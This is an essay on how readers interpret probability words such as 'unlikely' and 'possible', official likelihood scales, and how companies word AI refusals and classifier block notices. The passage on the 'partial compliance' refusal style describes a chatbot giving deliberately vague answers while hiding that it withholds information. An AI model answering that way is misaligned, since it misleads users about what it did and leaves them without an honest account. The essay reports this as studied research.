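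Context probably affects how people interpret probability words more than how they interpret numbers. Dhami and Mandel cite an eye-tracking study in which people looked longer at the surrounding information when a probability was verbal. They also note that intelligence analysts gave low-probability words higher values, and high-probability words lower values, when the words described failure rather than success. The values were therefore closer together for failure. The same effect would make probability words harder to tell apart in block notices, since a block is bad news for nearly everyone who gets one.

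An event's severity has a smaller effect, at least in medicine. Andreadis and colleagues found that people estimated the probability of a "rare" event at 10.1% on average when it was severe and 14.1% when it was mild. For "common" events, the averages were 43.1% and 50.5%. Readers seem to lower their estimates a little when the outcome is serious, but the confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, and by a lot for "rare" events.

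How people interpret probability words also depends on who they are. Patients take these words to mean greater risks than clinicians do, according to Dhami and Mandel. In climate science, the public takes words for high probabilities to mean lower probabilities than experts intend, and words for low probabilities to mean higher ones. Writers are unlikely to notice such gaps, because people's sense of whether they have communicated well is unrelated to whether they have. Official lists that assign a numerical range to each word are one attempt to close the gap. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested ways of showing such ranges to 924 readers.

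### Who prefers words and who prefers numbers

A more direct solution would be to give the probability as a number. Researchers describe a preference paradox, in which people often prefer to state a probability in words but to receive it as a number. *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, by Juanchich and Sirota, cites a 1993 experiment in which 45% of participants said they usually preferred words when giving an opinion, while 70% preferred numbers when receiving one.

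The evidence from patients mostly supports the part of the paradox that says people prefer to receive probabilities as numbers. Andreadis and colleagues examined 12 samples of patients and other members of the public, and in ten of them a majority (54% to 95%) preferred numbers, either alone or combined with words. In the six samples where people could choose a combination, between 18% and 54% did. But another study of patients, which Juanchich and Sirota cite, found an almost even split between words (35%) and numbers (32%), while 22% had no preference and 8% preferred both.

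How often people express uncertainty in words depends on what they are unsure about. Juanchich and Sirota interviewed 55 people who had to help someone with a quiz. Some questions were about facts, such as whether the Luster is a Norwegian fish. Others were about what a person would do, such as whether they would give blood if a neighbour asked, or about dice and cards. Participants used words in 83% of their answers about facts, 75% of those about people and 36% of those about dice and cards. A written version with 201 people gave a similar pattern (70%, 66% and 30%).

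Unlike uncertainty about fish, however, uncertainty about dice comes from chance rather than ignorance, and anyone can calculate it exactly. In a third experiment, Juanchich and Sirota gave 220 people a pie chart showing the precise probability for every question. The difference almost disappeared, with words making up about 42% of answers whatever the topic. People seem to use words mainly because their own uncertainty is vague. This fits another result Juanchich and Sirota cite, in which most speakers chose the numerical option when it was a range such as "30%–40%" rather than a single figure.

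Another explanation is that speakers use probability words to avoid blame if they turn out to be wrong. Juanchich and Sirota discuss only one test of this idea, and it gives the idea little support. Basketball experts did not use probability words more often when listeners had money at stake on the predictions, although listeners would be most likely to blame them in that situation.

A company that has only an uncalibrated score when it writes a notice is like the speaker with vague knowledge, and words match what it knows better than a precise percentage would. Readers may accept words in this case, since Teigen reports that people's preference for numbers weakens when the probability is imprecisely known. But a company that has measured how often flags like the engineer's are correct no longer has that reason for choosing "possible", and the engineer would probably prefer the figure or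 a range.

### Two phrases for the same chance

Even if every reader attached the same number to a word, the choice of word would still matter. "There is a small chance of rain" and "rain is unlikely" both suggest a probability of perhaps 15% or 20%, but the first draws attention to the rain and the second to the dry weather. Psychologists call this property directionality. A phrase is positive if it draws attention to the event happening, and negative if it draws attention to it not happening.

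Researchers can find a phrase's direction by asking people to complete a sentence that ends in "because". Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues did this with 481 people in the UK, as part of a series of eight experiments reported in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025). Half read that an event was "unlikely" and half that there was "a small possibility" of it. Everyone then chose between a reason why it would happen and a reason why it would not. For a flood, the reasons might be that the area is close to a river or far from one.

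| Phrase | Average probability | Chose a reason against the event |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 23.9% | 97% |
| There is a small possibility | 19.4% | 20% |

Readers of "unlikely" gave the event a slightly higher probability, but almost all of them still explained why it would not happen. Supplementary experiments that included "a small chance" had similar results.

A phrase can be directionally positive even when it describes a bad event. "A high risk of infection" is directionally positive because it draws attention to the infection. Numbers also have a direction, but a weaker one. According to Teigen, when people read that a team had a 30% chance of success, they gave reasons it might succeed about as often as reasons it might not. For unwelcome events, most people gave reasons the event might happen even at lower percentages. So a notice giving a 20% chance that a request is prohibited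 might still lead readers to think of reasons why it is.

The direction of a phrase also works as advice. Teigen describes an experiment in which participants read about a patient considering a new and controversial treatment for migraine. One group read that there was "some possibility" that it would help, another that this was "quite uncertain", and a third that the chance was 30–35%. People take both phrases to mean about 30–35%, so all three groups had roughly the same information. Juanchich (2024) reports that 91% of the "some possibility" group would recommend the treatment, compared with 58% of the group given the numerical chance and 32% of the "quite uncertain" group.

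A study cited by Dhami and Mandel makes it less likely that the advice differed because those participants took the two phrases to mean different probabilities. In that study, people recommended a treatment more often when the phrase was positive, even though their membership functions peaked at a lower probability for the positive phrase than for the negative one.

Directionality can also change how cautious people are. Juanchich and colleagues describe a computer game about landslides in which players were less likely to evacuate when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability". Dhami and Mandel point out that in such experiments, more evacuations mean more safety but also more false alarms. A company makes the same trade-off when it lowers a classifier's threshold.

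The effect has limits. In another of the 2025 experiments, 802 people in the UK read a statement about global warming of 3 °C from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel. Those who read that this warming was "unlikely" thought on average that 42 out of 100 scientists would agree with the statement, compared with 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". But the wording made no significant difference to how concerned they were. In a later experiment, it affected concern but had little or no effect on perceived agreement when the forecast was more extreme than people already expected. The phrase's effect depended partly on what readers already believed.

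A negative phrase can also imply that the speaker is correcting someone. Teigen explains that people tend to call a 60% chance "probable" if the estimate has risen from 30%, but "not certain" if it has fallen from 90%. They also choose negative phrases in reply to someone who has overestimated the chances. So readers told that something is "not certain" may infer that the speaker thinks they were too confident.

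### Softening bad news and owning the doubt

Speakers also choose weak words to be polite. Doctors may tell a patient that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and keep "probably" for when they are quite certain. According to Teigen, patients often recognise the understatement and correct for it, but those who take the words literally can underestimate how serious their situation is.

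Dhami and Mandel report the same behaviour in a study where participants had to tell a friend that the friend's stocks had a 50% chance of losing value. Those who wanted to spare the friend's feelings were more likely to call this "a small probability", while those who only wanted to inform were more likely to call it "evenly probable". This matters because the probability that listeners infer from a polite phrase predicts whether they intend to sell.

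A speaker can also use a weak word to protect himself, so that he can say later that he never claimed to be sure. His choice of word then partly determines how a wrong prediction affects his credibility. A company that writes "possible" in a notice might mean that the chance is moderate, or it might want to avoid offending the reader or accusing a customer who might complain. If the reader suspects politeness, she may read "possible" as "probable", and the hedge won't reassure her as intended.

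A phrase can also suggest where the uncertainty comes from. Verbs such as "believe", "suspect" and "doubt" describe the state of mind of a person or organisation, while "may" and "could" can express uncertainty without mentioning anyone. Teigen describes an experiment in which people explained why they were a certain percentage "confident" by referring to their own knowledge or memory, but more often used frequencies and other outside facts to explain why an event was a certain percentage "likely". If users read these messages the same way, "we are not confident about this request" would suggest that the company knows too little, while "requests like this are unlikely to be harmful" would suggest that it has data on how often such requests are harmful.

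### Reading four notices

Suppose the engineer could receive any of four notices about her exploit request: "possibly harmful", "may violate our policy", "suspected misuse" or "we are not certain this is allowed". The experiments mostly concern weather, medicine, climate and intelligence, and people reading about floods have no request that could be refused, so the following interpretations of the notices are inferences.

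If she read "possibly harmful" as the average participant in the medical studies did, she would take it to mean a chance of about 43%, though another reader could reasonably take it to mean 10% or 80%. She also has to guess what the percentage refers to, as with OpenAI's "possible cybersecurity risk" banner. The phrase is directionally positive, so she would probably think first of ways her request could be harmful. It casts doubt on the request but doesn't imply that she meant harm, since a person can ask for something dangerous with good intentions.

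"May violate our policy" is probably closest to "may happen", which most people in the quiz put between 20% and 60%. The match is imperfect because "may happen" is about a future event, whereas her request either already breaks the rule or doesn't. The percentage now clearly refers to a violation, so the notice is more informative than "possibly harmful". It is also more accusatory, because violating a policy means doing something wrong, even though the grammatical subject is the request rather than her. A reader used to polite understatement might take it to mean "you broke a rule, and we are putting it nicely".

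The number is hardest to estimate for "suspected misuse", because the quiz did not include "suspected". The nearest comparison is "we believe", which had a median of 75% in *Perception of Probability Words* (2019), a survey of mostly undergraduate students. Suspicion is usually weaker than belief, so some readers would put "suspected" well below that. Although the word makes the accusation less certain, the accusation itself is the clearest of the four, because misuse requires a user who misuses something and the engineer is the only candidate. "Suspected" also implies that somebody suspects her, although possibly no person has looked at the request.

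"We are not certain this is allowed" expresses the probability that the request is permitted, rather than prohibited. Teigen cites a study in which people took "not certain" to mean anything from 5% to 70%. If that range applies here, she could put the chance that her request is prohibited anywhere from 30% to 95%. The sentence does not accuse her of anything, and "we" places the doubt with the company. But "not certain" is directionally negative, so she would probably look for reasons why the request is not allowed, and she might feel that the company was correcting her for assuming it was. If the phrase works as advice, as "quite uncertain" did for the migraine treatment, it could also discourage her from trying again or appealing.

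All four notices could make the engineer look more suspicious than the evidence warrants. In the invented traffic described earlier, only 16% of flagged requests were prohibited. An average reader told that such a request is "possibly" prohibited, or "may" be, would put the chance at least twice that high. The median reading of "unlikely" in the quiz was 20%, so that word would probably come much closer.

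A notice could therefore read, "This request is unlikely to break our rules, but we have blocked it." This wording would clear the engineer of almost all suspicion, but she would wonder why the company had blocked her. "There is a small chance that this request breaks our rules" gives nearly the same probability and makes the block easier to understand, because it draws attention to the case the company is worried about. But it also leaves her under slightly more suspicion.

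## Standardized likelihood vocabularies and graded warnings

An organisation that prefers words to numbers can define its words in advance. In a standardized likelihood vocabulary, "likely" might mean 55–80% in everything the organisation publishes. Intelligence agencies, climate scientists and food safety regulators have such lists. Psychologists have tested several lists and found that many readers interpret the words differently from the official definitions, even with the list at hand.

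### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence officials told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds the officials had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

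Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then put the same question to the other members of the board that had agreed to the wording. The lowest answer was odds of 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to prevent this with a chart. Their first version started from eleven phrases and attached odds to each. They abandoned it because intelligence evidence rarely supports such fine distinctions and readers would not notice them. The second version started from the odds and had only five levels.

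| Kent's phrase | Probability | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

The ranges leave gaps, including one from 12% to 20%. In the invented traffic described earlier, 16% of flagged requests were prohibited, so Kent's chart has no phrase for the average chance that a flag is correct. Ho, Budescu and colleagues also point out in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that Kent did not base the chart on research into how analysts or their readers understood the phrases.

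Kent left "possible" off the chart because he wanted to reserve it for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. He also ruled out modifiers, so analysts could no longer write "serious possibility" or "barely possible". A company with an uncalibrated score could honestly use "possible" in Kent's sense, since it can neither exclude misuse nor say how probable it is. But the engineer would have to know that the company meant the word this way, and Kent warned that readers stop paying attention to "possible" when they see it too often about minor matters.

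Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that he was giving language a false precision. He conceded that there were probably as many poets among the readers as among the writers, and that such readers would miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer had chosen the word. He gave up on printing the chart at the back of every estimate. According to a CIA article, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976. A numerical scale became official policy across US intelligence only in 2015.

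### Four scales and their different meanings

*Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, contains that scale. It is a directive from ODNI, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. NATO has used a simpler scale in its intelligence doctrine since 2016. The IPCC scale has ten phrases, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) adapted nine from them. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) sets out those nine for EFSA staff. The table puts similar phrases in the same row.

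| Phrase | ICD 203 | NATO | IPCC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 95–99% | – | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | – | – | 95–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely (NATO: highly likely) | 80–95% | Over 90% | 90–100% | 90–95% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 60–90% | 66–100% | 66–90% |
| More likely than not | – | – | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Even chance (IPCC, EFSA: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 40–60% | 33–66% | 33–66% |
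| Unlikely | 20–45% | 10–40% | 0–33% | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely (NATO: highly unlikely) | 5–20% | Under 10% | 0–10% | 5–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | – | – | 0–5% | 1–5% |
| Almost no chance (IPCC: exceptionally unlikely; EFSA: almost impossible) | 1–5% | – | 0–1% | 0–1% |

An event with an 85% chance is "very likely" to an American analyst but only "likely" to the other three organisations. The 16% chance that an average flag is correct would be "very unlikely" under ICD 203 and "unlikely" under the others. A user who knew one of these scales could misread the wording of a company that used another. Ho and colleagues found that the US scale and one from Britain's Defence Intelligence disagreed on every phrase, even though the two countries are close allies. The British scale defined "realistic possibility" as 25–50%, but the median answer in Kucharski's quiz was 60%, so at least half of the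 people who took the quiz would have misunderstood the phrase.

The IPCC's ranges also overlap. An event with a 0.5% chance is "exceptionally unlikely", but it is also "very unlikely" and "unlikely", because all three ranges start at zero. *Words or Numbers?* (2025), an experiment that compares IPCC phrases with percentages, uses 25% as the numerical counterpart of "unlikely", a word whose official range includes 1%. Wintle and colleagues note that readers may reasonably wonder whether "likely" stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins. It doesn't, although most people would expect it to. EFSA removed most of these overlaps when it adapted the scale.

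### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC uses a second scale to rate how good the evidence is. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter on the panel's methods, describes it as a qualitative scale of confidence that reflects the amount of evidence and how much experts agree. Likelihood, by contrast, is a numerical probability based on statistics or expert judgment.

Distinguishing likelihood from confidence would be useful to a company that blocks requests. Suppose its reviewers checked 5,000 flagged exploit requests and found that 800 (16%) were prohibited. In a policy area the company opened last week, they checked 25 flagged requests and found that four (also 16%) were prohibited. The likelihood is the same in both areas, but the company should have much more confidence in the first figure because a few more reviews could easily change the second.

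People use "confidence" to mean both how likely a judgment is to be right and how much evidence supports it. If a notice read "we have low confidence in this block", a user could take it to mean that the block was probably wrong or that the company had little data about such blocks. To avoid this confusion, ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. It also directs them to explain what causes the uncertainty, such as gaps in their information.

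Specialists have had trouble keeping likelihood and confidence apart. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017), one of the panel's working groups had relied mostly on likelihood, while another mixed the two. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) provided common rules. But *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three later IPCC reports, notes that critics still found the framework's distinctions unclear and its application inconsistent. Users who have had no such guidance are unlikely to distinguish likelihood from confidence any better when they read a one-sentence notice.

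### What readers make of the official ranges

A standardized vocabulary works only if readers take each word to mean its official range. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested this with sentences from IPCC reports. Participants estimated the lowest, highest and most probable values the authors meant by "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". One group saw only the sentences, another could consult the IPCC's table, and a third saw the range printed beside each word. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that the third group's answers agreed best with the official ranges. Budescu's team later found the same pattern in samples from 24 countries.

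However, agreement was low in every group. In one later study summarised by Wintle and colleagues, participants' best estimates fell within the official range 21% of the time with no help, 19% with the table and 30% with the range beside the word. On average, they put "unlikely" at 44% and "likely" at 54%, only ten points apart. In another study, best estimates fell within the range 27% of the time with a link to the table and 40% with the range in the sentence. Participants opened the table about one time in eight.

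Some of this failure may come from the IPCC's scale, because a reader who takes "likely" to mean 50% or 60% is using the word normally but falls outside the scale's range of 66–100%. The way the range is written matters too. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which readers' estimates stayed further from the middle of the scale when they saw both ends of a range, such as "66–100%", than when they saw only ">66%". People's interpretations of the phrases also correlated with their political ideology and their views on climate change.

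Ho and colleagues used American participants' interpretations of the phrases to set new boundaries between them, then checked those boundaries against answers from Britain and Australia. The IPCC's ranges had contained 27% of the British and 25% of the Australian best estimates. The new ranges contained between 41% and 50%, depending on the country and the method. In the new scales, "very likely" started at 65% or 75% instead of 90%. These scales fit ordinary usage better, but an organisation that adopted them would lose its word for chances above 90%, and at least half of readers' best estimates would still fall outside the ranges.

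### Printing the range beside the word

The US intelligence scale gives a fairer test because its ranges do not overlap. Wintle and colleagues showed 924 participants, most of them Australian, eight statements from real US intelligence reports. The statements contained the same four phrases as Budescu's. Participants saw them in one of four formats: with no explanation, a link to the full table, a range that appeared when they hovered over the phrase, or the range in brackets after the phrase.

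The researchers measured agreement by how much each participant's range overlapped with the official one. If someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, for example, their range shared 10 points with the official 5–20%. The two ranges together covered 19 points (1–20%), so the overlap was 10/19, or 53%.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this measure gives lower scores to more precise interpretations. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% is within the official 55–80% range but scores only 60%. Mandel and Irwin re-analysed the data by calculating how much of each participant's range lay inside the official one, and handled missing and contradictory answers more cautiously.

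| Format | Overlap, Wintle and colleagues | Overlap, re-analysis | Best estimate in official range, Wintle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

Agreement is higher with the new measure, but brackets help far more than a link or a hover in both analyses. One reason is that many people never looked at the explanations. Only 47% of those with the link ever opened the table, and those who did opened it for an average of two statements out of eight. Among people who used the link or the hover at least once, overlap on the original measure rose to 44% for the link and 49% for the hover, still well below the 66% for brackets.

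Of the four phrases, "unlikely" had the worst agreement in both analyses. Participants took "likely" and "unlikely" to be more extreme than the official ranges imply, even when the range was shown in brackets. Showing the range reduced the differences between readers most for "very unlikely" and "very likely".

These results do not show whether the word adds anything when the range is given. Mandel and Irwin tested this with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. Participants saw the NATO scale and then read an analyst's forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or, in another version, die. The forecast gave the probability as a word ("likely"), a word with its range ("likely", with a 60–90% chance), or the range alone. Participants could still see the forecast while they estimated the probability the analyst had in mind. The table compares the participants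 who had seen the full scale.

| Forecast | Best estimate in official range | Best estimate within a point of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 69% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 6% |

When people saw only the word, their median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%, although they had read the official definitions moments before. Many may have chosen 50% to mean "I don't know". About 11% of the word-only group gave 50% as their best estimate with virtually no range around it, and Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people do not connect probability words with numbers at all. Even with everyone who answered close to 50% excluded, the word-only group's estimates were less extreme than the range-only group's.

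Printing the range therefore fixed the worst problem, which was that readers hardly distinguished "likely" from "unlikely". But about three in ten participants still gave a best estimate outside the range printed in front of them, so forgetting the scale or not opening the table cannot explain their answers. People with better numerical skills agreed with the scale somewhat more often, which weakens the common argument that organisations should use words to help readers who struggle with numbers.

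The word itself had no measurable benefit, and it may have done harm in another setting. Mandel and Irwin cite a 2016 study by Knapp and colleagues about the side effects of a cancer treatment. Some people read a word with a number, such as "common" and "up to 1 in 10", and others read only the number. Both groups overestimated the risks, but those who saw the word overestimated them by much more.

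A bracketed range also creates an ambiguity. In "likely (55–80%)", the range defines the word, but a reader could easily take it as the analyst's estimate for the event. The analyst might believe the chance is 75–85%, which spans two of the official categories. Mandel and Irwin recommend leaving out the word, so that the range can be the analyst's own estimate. None of these experiments tested whether a range cancels the directionality of the word beside it.

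### Would a scale suit a block notice?

An official who receives intelligence reports every week can learn what "likely" means in them. Analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit that Wintle and colleagues describe added a score out of ten to their probability words from 2004 to 2011, writing for example "very unlikely (1/10)". They resisted at first, because numbers might look like scientific measurements, but they got used to the scores. The engineer, by contrast, might see one block notice this year and has no reason to learn its vocabulary.

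Professionals don't always use a scale either. A writer in The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments reports that only a tiny percentage of them used the ICD 203 framework, and considers its divisions too fine for forecasts of human behaviour.

Defining the words on a help page would not help much either. Participants in the experiments had agreed to spend time on probability words, and half of them still ignored a clearly marked link. The engineer has less reason to follow one, because she wants to get back to testing her patch. The caveats in Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation have the same weakness as the linked tables, so if a company uses a scale, it should put the number in the notice itself.

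EFSA's guidance tells staff to put the number first and the word second, as in "66–90% certain (likely)", because English speakers then interpret the expression more consistently. It also advises against words like "about" and "up to", which people interpret in different ways. It recommends stating the probability of the more likely outcome, because someone who hears that experts are "5% certain" of something may not realise that the experts are 95% certain of the opposite.

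If the company applied this advice to an average flag in the invented traffic, it would tell the engineer that it was 84% certain her request was permitted. That is accurate, but like the "unlikely to break our rules" notice, it would leave her wondering why the company had blocked her. EFSA reserves percentages of certainty for expert judgments and prefers frequencies for how often something happens. Since precision is a frequency, a better version might be: "Of every 100 requests flagged like yours, 16 break our rules." This wording shows that the figure describes a group of requests and that nobody has investigated hers.

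#### Very small probabilities

Most probability scales are coarsest at the low end, where many of a cautious classifier's judgments may fall. For example, a company using the 99-to-1 weighting of errors described earlier blocks everything above 1%. NATO's scale has one phrase, "highly unlikely", for everything below 10%, so a 9% chance and a 0.1% chance get the same label, although the first is ninety times the second. ICD 203 splits that range at 5%, and EFSA has three phrases for it.

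More phrases won't help if readers don't take them literally. When Wintle and colleagues asked people what "almost no chance" meant without context, they gave probabilities above the official 1–5%, the same pattern as in climate science. The researchers suggest reserving some words for very narrow ranges, such as 0–5% or even 0–1%, but warn that people may struggle to remember or distinguish more than seven categories. People usually come up with only five or six probability words when asked to produce their own.

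If a company tells a user that there is "almost no chance" that her request is prohibited, she will therefore probably imagine a higher chance than the company intended. The company can distinguish very different risks without new vocabulary by writing "2 in 100" or "2 in 1,000", though the research on "up to 1 in 10" shows that people can overestimate risks from numbers too.

#### Where the number would come from

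A company can accurately translate a guard model's score of 0.7 into "likely (55–80%)" only if the score is calibrated. Standard wording doesn't make an uncalibrated score more reliable, and the bracketed range could make matters worse because it looks like the result of a measurement.

The company can estimate the share of flagged requests that are actually prohibited by reviewing a random sample of the requests its classifier flags. This takes far less work than measuring the base rate, since prohibited requests are much more common among flagged requests than in all traffic. Suppose reviewers examine 100 flags and find 16 prohibited requests. By the usual approximation, the true share probably lies between about 9% and 23%, which spans parts of EFSA's "very unlikely" and "unlikely" ranges. With 64 prohibited requests in a sample of 400, the interval narrows to about 12–20%, entirely within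 "unlikely". A few hundred reviews can therefore be enough to choose a word, unless the rule depends on intent, which reviewers often cannot judge either.

An average can also lead to the wrong word. In the invented example, 80% of the highest-scoring flags were correct, but only 3% of the rest were. By EFSA's scale, the company should tell users in the first group that their requests are "likely" to be prohibited and users in the second that theirs are "extremely unlikely" to be. Calling both "unlikely" because the average is 16% would be wrong for nearly everyone. The company would need at least two notices and have to review samples from each group again whenever it changed the classifier or its traffic shifted.

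### Two products that grade a classifier's verdict

Google's Chrome browser has two levels of warning for downloads that its classifiers flag as risky. Google's security team explained the system in July 2024. A "suspicious" file has a lower-confidence verdict and an unknown risk of harm, while a "dangerous" file has a high-confidence verdict and a high risk of harm. Chrome uses different icons, colours and text for the two levels.

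Each level of Chrome's scale combines how sure the system is with how bad the harm would be. No level fits well for a file that is probably harmless but would do great damage if it weren't, or for one that is certainly unwanted but only a nuisance. The engineer's exploit request is like the first file. If a company used Chrome's scale for her notice, "suspicious" would understate the possible harm and "dangerous" would overstate the evidence against her. Google's Gemini filters avoid this problem by rating likelihood and severity separately.

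Google reported that people bypassed fewer download warnings after the redesign and heeded them more quickly. It did not publish the size of either change, or error rates or separate results for the two warning levels, so it is hard to tell whether the grading worked. A drop in bypassed warnings is good when the files are malicious, but when they are harmless, it means more people have given up files they needed. If the grading works, people should become more willing to open a harmless file marked "suspicious" than one marked "dangerous".

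Google gave one figure, that files sent for a deeper scan were over 50 times as likely to be malware as downloads in general. This is little help in judging how often a warning is right unless readers also know what share of all downloads is malware. If one download in 10,000 were malware, a file 50 times as likely to be malware would still have a 199 in 200 chance of being harmless.

Turnitin, whose software checks students' work, instead stopped showing its least reliable scores. Its detector estimates what percentage of a document AI wrote. In May 2023, its chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, acknowledged that false positives were more common when this percentage was below 20%. Turnitin first added an asterisk to those scores as a warning. It later removed the number, so teachers see only an asterisk for results from 1% to 19%.

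The percentage measures how much of the text looks AI-written, not how sure the detector is. A teacher could easily confuse the two and read 15% as a 15% chance that the student cheated. Without the number, that mistake is harder to make. The asterisk resembles Kent's "possible" because it marks a result the company is unwilling to put a figure on. But it also shows that the result was not zero, so a suspicious teacher may still hold it against the student, who cannot point to a low score in reply.

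Turnitin said its false positive rate was below 1% for documents in which it found at least 20% AI writing, and around 4% for individual sentences. When it introduced the asterisk for scores below 20%, where it had found false positives to be more common, it did not give the false positive rate for those documents or any evidence of how teachers interpreted the symbol.

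## When a language model words the refusal

A language model writes each refusal for a specific request, so it could in principle tell the engineer what made her exploit request look risky and how close the decision was. That would help her only if the model used words like "likely" roughly as she does and the reason it gave had influenced the decision.

### How users react to different refusals

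An early paper, *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), compared four styles of denial: baseline, factual, diverting and opinionated. One of its two studies covered technical limits on what the model could do, and the other covered policies restricting its answers. Participants found the baseline style, a brief denial with no reason, more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

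*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment with 480 people in the United States. Each participant had eight exchanges with chatbots, for a total of 3,840 rated answers. Before each exchange, participants read a question and a motive to adopt. For example, the question "What methods are commonly used to prevent network intrusions?" was paired with the role of either an IT specialist protecting an employer or an intruder trying to get past the defences. Participants then read an answer written in advance by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and rated it on scales from 1 to 7.

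The answers came in five styles: a full answer, a direct refusal with no reason, an explained refusal that gave a reason, a redirection that declined but offered related information, and what the researchers call partial compliance. A partial compliance answer stayed on topic but was deliberately vague and didn't mention that anything was missing. The table shows how far each style's average rating was from that of a full answer.

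| Style | Satisfaction | Transparency | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −2.63 | −2.36 | +2.85 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −1.10 | −1.45 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −1.77 | −1.71 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −0.94 | −0.62 | +1.11 |

On a seven-point scale, full answers scored 5.52 for satisfaction, partial compliance about 4.1, and direct refusals only about 2.1. Giving a reason for a refusal raised its perceived transparency by 1.53 points but satisfaction by only 0.77. People apparently noticed that the chatbot was being more open, but they still hadn't got what they asked for.

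The transparency ratings also show a problem with relying on users' impressions. Participants rated partial compliance about as transparent as an explained refusal, although it hid the fact that the chatbot was withholding information and they had no way to see what was missing. A company that chose its wording by these ratings alone could favor answers that hide the refusal.

The engineer's reaction might differ from the participants' for another reason. All 20 questions in the experiment looked harmless, including one about how vaccines work, so a refusal must often have seemed absurd. Someone who asks for a working exploit is more likely to expect a refusal. This could matter a lot, because satisfaction depended mostly on how well the answer matched participants' expectations and hardly at all on the motive they had adopted. But participants rated both the match and their satisfaction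 right after reading the answer, so the two ratings may partly measure the same feeling.

Neither partial help nor a flat refusal tells the user that the system was unsure about her. A system could say "I can't answer that" with any level of certainty. The explained refusals didn't express this doubt either. In the sample refusal that Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o as a guide, the reason was that the information "could potentially enable harmful activities". As in Anthropic's API explanation, the hedge is about the harm, not about whether the refusal is correct. The experiment didn't include an answer like "I may have misjudged your request", so it doesn't show how people would react to one.

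### What models write when they decline

Current models don't seem to express doubt about their refusals on their own. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. They used another model to classify the 3,200 responses, after checking its labels against human ones. The models declined 77% of the time. No model hedged its refusals, and 90% of the refusals were explicit.

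Seventy percent of the refusals gave an ethical reason, such as that the request was harmful or illegal, and 23% gave no reason. Only 6% referred to the company's rules, and 1% to the model's own inability. The share of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models that included an apology fell from more than 90% for models released in early 2024 to 4% or less by early 2026.

The lack of hedges is not very surprising, because the researchers kept only requests that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe, and a model has little reason to be tentative about refusing to help with a stabbing. The results don't show how the same models word a refusal when the request is ambiguous. They might use the same style, which would be a bad fit for the engineer. Giving an ethical reason would imply that she had asked for something wrong. A policy reason, such as "I can't write working exploits for general users",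 would be more accurate, since Anthropic restricts exploit building whatever the user's purpose, and it would make clear that the limit comes from the company.

### When a model writes "likely"

Suppose a model did express doubt and told the engineer that her request was "unlikely" to be misuse. Even if the model's estimate were perfect, she could misread it, because she might take "unlikely" to mean a different probability from the one the model estimated.

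In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models on 11 expressions of probability, from "impossible" to "certain". They asked each model ten times for the number from 0 to 100 that fits each expression, and compared the averages with a summary of 20 older studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did and closely matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

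The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. If a model wrote that misuse was "possible", a typical reader would infer a lower chance than the model would assign to the word. But the models also disagreed with each other most about this word, and the gap would be only about 8 points against the 43% average from the medical studies described earlier. Individual readers differ from each other by more than that, so the mismatch between models and people is a fairly small part of the problem with "possible".

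The models also gave higher probabilities than people did for other words, including "unlikely" and "improbable". As a result, pairs such as "unlikely" and "likely" are closer to exact opposites for models than for people. The models' average values for those two words added up to about 96%, compared with 85% for people. A model could therefore treat "unlikely to be allowed" and "likely to be prohibited" as nearly interchangeable, although readers do not.

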